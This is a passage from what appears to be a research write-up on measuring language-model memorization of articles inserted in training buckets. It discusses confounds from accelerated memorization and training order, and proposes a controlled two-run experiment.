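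If ordinary text has the same effect, six exposures to an article could produce more memorization in a run where the model has already memorized hundreds of other articles. In the formula at the start of the section, this would increase s_d but not s₀, so subtracting the control score would not remove the increase. The order of training would also matter, because a model trained on one bucket after another would have had the most practice at memorizing by the time it reached the last one.

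The size of the effect in a typical bucket experiment is uncertain. The random strings were much more alike than ordinary articles are, and the model trained on each one 50 times in a row. In a bucket experiment, the model usually sees each article fewer times, and other text separates the repetitions.

To test this directly, researchers could train two models from the same checkpoint, one on all the buckets and the other on a single bucket, with ordinary text replacing the rest. Each article in that bucket would appear at the same steps in both runs. If the first model memorized the bucket better, the other buckets must have helped. The control set could then indicate how, since near copies would also improve the control scores, whereas faster memorization would not. *Hubble* made a similar check with whole categories of text and found little difference, but its inserted texts made up less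 than 0.1% of the training data. The check would be more informative at the much higher shares common in short continued-pretraining runs.
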